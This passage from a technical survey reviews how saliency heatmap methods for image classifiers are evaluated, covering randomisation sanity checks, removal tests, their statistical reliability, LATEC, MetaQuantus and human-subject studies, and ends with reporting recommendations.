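Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the same conflict between tests using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran a removal test on three convolutional networks, replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. When they randomised the weights instead, Guided Backpropagation did worse than these three methods.

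Their main explanation is that SSIM favours noisy heatmaps. One factor in its formula, for a patch of heatmap A and the same patch of heatmap B, is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ with the index AB is the covariance of the two patches, the σ² terms are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor almost zero. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

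Suppose a method draws the same pattern whatever the weights are, with a variance of 1. With C = 0.01, the factor is 2.01/2.01, or 1, and the method fails. Now add speckle with a variance of 3 that is different for every network. The covariance is still 1, but each variance is now 4, so the factor falls to 2.01/8.01, or 0.25. The method now looks much better, though its heatmaps contain no more information about the model. Gradient heatmaps are speckled, so this may explain some of their success.

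Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network's weights from the top layer down should leave a good heatmap partly unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no higher layer can, whether its weights are learned or random. Strongly active channels also tend to stay influential. If one group of channels is ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger total effect only about 6% of the time. In a residual network, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals.

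This is a good reason not to expect large changes at the start of the procedure. It is less convincing at the end, when the lower layers have been randomized too. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps still resembled the originals at that point.

The conflicting removal test has its own biases. It ranked regions by their average heatmap value, and if the values kept their sign, a gradient's positive and negative speckles would have largely cancelled out. The critics also had a stake, since all five people who wrote the 2015 comparison that LRP won co-wrote the critics' paper. But their argument about SSIM is mathematical and doesn't depend on who made it.

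Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test. They recommend using it only as a yes-or-no check of whether a heatmap depends on the weights, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Two attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage that noise gives a heatmap. Their first version of the test randomises the layers from the bottom up and averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. In the example above, averaging 50 independent speckle patterns would reduce their variance from 3 to 0.06 and raise the factor from 0.25 to 0.94, which would expose the fixed pattern.

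The gradient's and SmoothGrad's scores got much worse, while Guided Backpropagation's barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the difference between methods therefore has some other cause, or comes from speckle that this kind of averaging doesn't remove.

Their second version drops the comparison of heatmaps. It sorts the values of a heatmap into bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. It then measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network becomes random:

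$$\text{score}=\frac{\xi_{\text{random}}-\xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

If the heatmap's entropy is 2 for the trained network and 2.5 for the random one, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its heatmap should become more disordered.

This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. But it may have replaced the earlier bias with one against the gradient, because a heatmap that is already disordered can't become much more disordered. The histogram also doesn't record where the values are, so moving every mark to a different part of the image wouldn't change the score. In some experiments, a random heatmap outranked LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, though by small margins.

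Every method's heatmaps changed at least somewhat when the weights became random, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass if the test is scored yes or no. If so, the test rules out few methods, as Yona and Greenfeld suspected.

CLEVR-XAI gives another reason to doubt that Guided Backpropagation is just an edge detector. Each scene has between three and ten objects, and the question is about one of them. If every count from three to ten were equally common and the objects were all the same size, a method that outlined every object equally would put about 18% of its value on the right one. Guided Backpropagation put 58% there, so its heatmaps must depend on how the network uses the question.

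Another benchmark with a known answer, *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023), separately scored pixels that count for a class and pixels that count against it. Guided Backpropagation had good precision on the positive pixels and poor precision on the negative ones. This is expected, because its rule discards negative signals during the backward pass. It can therefore locate evidence for a class fairly well but evidence against it poorly. CLEVR-XAI's masks test only where the evidence is, not whether it counts for or against a class.

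### Agreement from one image to the next

Removal tests also disagree with each other. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed statistics that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They trained one small network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and scored heatmaps for all 10,000 test images. They tested four methods: sensitivity analysis, gradient times input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), with an edge detector and 100 random rankings as controls.

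They computed AOPC over 100 single-pixel removals, in both orders. They also measured faithfulness by removing one pixel at a time and correlating the fall in the class score with the pixel's heatmap value. They replaced removed pixels with either the mean colour or random colours.

When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best if they were replaced with the mean colour, and SHAP scored best if they were replaced with random colours. Sensitivity analysis tied with deep Taylor decomposition with the mean colour and scored better than it with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector scored best, and gradient times input scored worst.

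The edge detector doesn't use the network at all. Tomsett and colleagues think it did well because it ranks large areas of even colour at the bottom, and painting a patch of sky with the mean colour removes little that matters. The signed methods did badly because the pixels at the bottom of their rankings are evidence against the class rather than irrelevant. The signed methods did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was least confident, with a probability of 0.8 or below.

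The next question was whether different images put the methods in the same order. Krippendorff's α measures this by comparing the disagreement between images with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings might as well be random. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. For the four methods without the edge detector, the values were:

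| Measure | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, mainly because the images agreed on where to rank it.

The average ranking can be informative even when α is low. Suppose method A beats method B on 60% of images. The ranking then differs between two randomly chosen images 48% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so α is only 0.04. Yet over 10,000 images, a 60% share is far too large to be luck. The average can show which method is usually better, but it is little help in deciding which heatmap to trust for a particular image.

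Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the measures with each other across images. For sensitivity analysis, the correlation between faithfulness and AOPC with the most relevant pixels replaced first was 0.34. Two versions of the same AOPC test that differed only in their replacement colours had a correlation of 0.62.

The correlation between AOPC scores in the two removal orders was 0.28 for sensitivity analysis and 0.77 for SHAP. These positive correlations mean the tests disagree. A good heatmap has a high AOPC when the most relevant pixels are removed first and a low one when the least relevant are removed first, so consistent tests should give a negative correlation. A likely reason for the disagreement is that the class score of some images falls whichever pixels are removed. The AOPC of a single image would then reflect the image as much as the heatmap. Frogs, for example, generally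 had better scores than other classes in one removal order and worse scores in the other.

Tomsett and colleagues used one network and very small photographs, and they present the experiment as showing that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### More measures, more things measured

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) widened the comparison with a benchmark called LATEC, which covers several kinds of network and includes both ordinary images and three-dimensional data. Its 20 measures fall into three groups. Faithfulness measures test whether a heatmap follows the model's behaviour, robustness measures test whether it is stable, and complexity measures test whether it is concise enough to understand.

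The groups' disagreement is not surprising. A method that always marked the same pixel in the middle of the picture would be perfectly stable and very concise, but its heatmaps would contain no information about the model. Averaging all 20 measures would overrate this method, so methods should be ranked separately for each group.

Robustness scores can also reflect the network's behavior instead of the heatmap's quality. The usual test adds a little noise to an image and checks whether the heatmap changes. But if the noise changes the network's prediction, a faithful heatmap should change too. In one example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), noise between −0.05 and 0.05 caused the network to misclassify about half of the altered images, and raising the limit to 0.06 increased this to 85%.

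One proposed test compares heatmaps only for images that get nearly the same logit. It trains a separate generator for each original image to produce these, with a penalty that controls how far the logit may move. This removes the most obvious flaw, but two images can have the same logit for different reasons. A network might recognise a dog by its ears in one picture and by its tail in a slightly altered version, and then the heatmaps should differ even though the output is the same.

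### Testing a measure

Researchers can check whether a measure behaves sensibly even without a known answer. Hedström and colleagues proposed a method for this, MetaQuantus, in 2023, and a 2024 paper by Hedström and other colleagues applied it to the randomisation tests. MetaQuantus makes minor and disruptive changes to the images or to the network's weights. Minor changes should leave the scores and the ranking of the methods about the same, while disruptive changes should alter both. This gives four numbers between 0 and 1, and their average is the measure's consistency score.

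The original randomisation test was compared with two repaired versions in 16 settings, which combined four pairings of network and data with four groups of heatmap methods. The entropy version came first in nine settings and the averaging version in the other seven, while the original came last in eight. But all three scored between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the gaps between them were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

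Such a check can expose a bad measure more easily than it can confirm a good one. For example, a measure that responded only to a heatmap's smoothness might well be consistent, staying steady under minor changes and reacting to disruptive ones, without measuring faithfulness.

### Picking the settings that win

Which method scores best often depends on the replacement value and other settings, so a developer could choose settings that favour a particular method, as *Back to the Baseline* warns.

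This can happen without bad intentions. Suppose five methods are equally good and each set-up ranks them at random. A developer who tries ten independent set-ups has an 89% chance of seeing their method come first at least once. Real set-ups overlap, so the chance would be lower, but if a paper reports only the winning set-up, readers can't tell whether the method won by luck.

A heatmap method can also be designed to do well on a particular test. Kiourti and colleagues give the example of a robustness measure based on the smallest change, to the marked pixels alone, that makes the network misclassify the image. The paper that introduced this measure also introduced GreedyAS, a heatmap method that searches for the pixels that score best on it. When GreedyAS scores best on that measure, this shows that its search works, but not that its heatmaps are better explanations.

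### Do the scores predict whether people can use a heatmap?

All these tests compare a heatmap with a model, but a heatmap is useful only if someone draws a correct conclusion from it, for instance that a classifier has made a mistake. Asking people which heatmaps they find clear, as in the student ratings of robust networks, doesn't show whether the heatmaps are useful, because people can be satisfied with an explanation and still be wrong about the model.

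Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen directly measured how well people work with an image classifier when shown heatmaps in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021). They tested 320 lay users and 11 experts on ordinary ImageNet photographs and pictures of dog breeds. Heatmaps were no more effective than similar images from the training set. On the dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, people using the classifier with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. The heatmaps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier did together.

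Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 1,150 participants, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). They tested whether studying heatmaps helped people predict what a classifier would do with new images. The benefit varied widely between tasks, which included spotting a biased classifier and understanding why a classifier fails. Automatic faithfulness scores were again a poor guide to which methods would help.

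These results don't show that the heatmaps were unfaithful. A heatmap can correctly mark a dog's head without showing whether the classifier used the shape of the ears or the colour of the fur, which someone predicting its next decision needs to know. Finding a watermark in the corner of an X-ray is easier, because its location alone reveals the problem. A good removal score might therefore be more useful for some jobs than for others, and a developer who wants to claim that a heatmap helps people has to test it with people doing the relevant job.

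### What a careful evaluation reports

The published recommendations are mostly to report more detail than a single best score. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist based on the idea that a heatmap has meaning only together with its assumptions, including what counts as a missing feature, which reference the method uses, and which altered images it considers. Readers of a gradient heatmap also need to know whether it keeps the gradient's sign, how it combines the colour channels, and whether it explains a logit or a probability.

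Tomsett and colleagues advise developers of heatmap methods to use several measures and several combinations of data and model, and to look for the sources of disagreement. They ask anyone who proposes a new measure to compare it directly with existing ones, try different versions of it, and look for ways to trick it. A random ranking isn't enough as a control, because their edge detector beat real methods in one removal order without using the network at all.

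Evaluators also need to choose settings carefully. They can fix the replacement value, the number of removals and each method's own options before the comparison, or choose them using images that are excluded from the final scores. If several settings are reasonable, evaluators should report the results for all of them, including those where the favoured method loses.

The randomisation test can supplement such an evaluation by checking whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* also treats the test as auxiliary, because the test doesn't directly assess the explanation of any real prediction.

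Tomsett and colleagues found that mean scores over 10,000 images had very narrow confidence intervals, while the scores of individual images varied widely. These intervals show how precisely the experiment measured the average. Someone relying on a single heatmap needs to know how often the method does badly, so the evaluator has to publish the distribution of scores over images, ideally next to the random control's scores on the same images.
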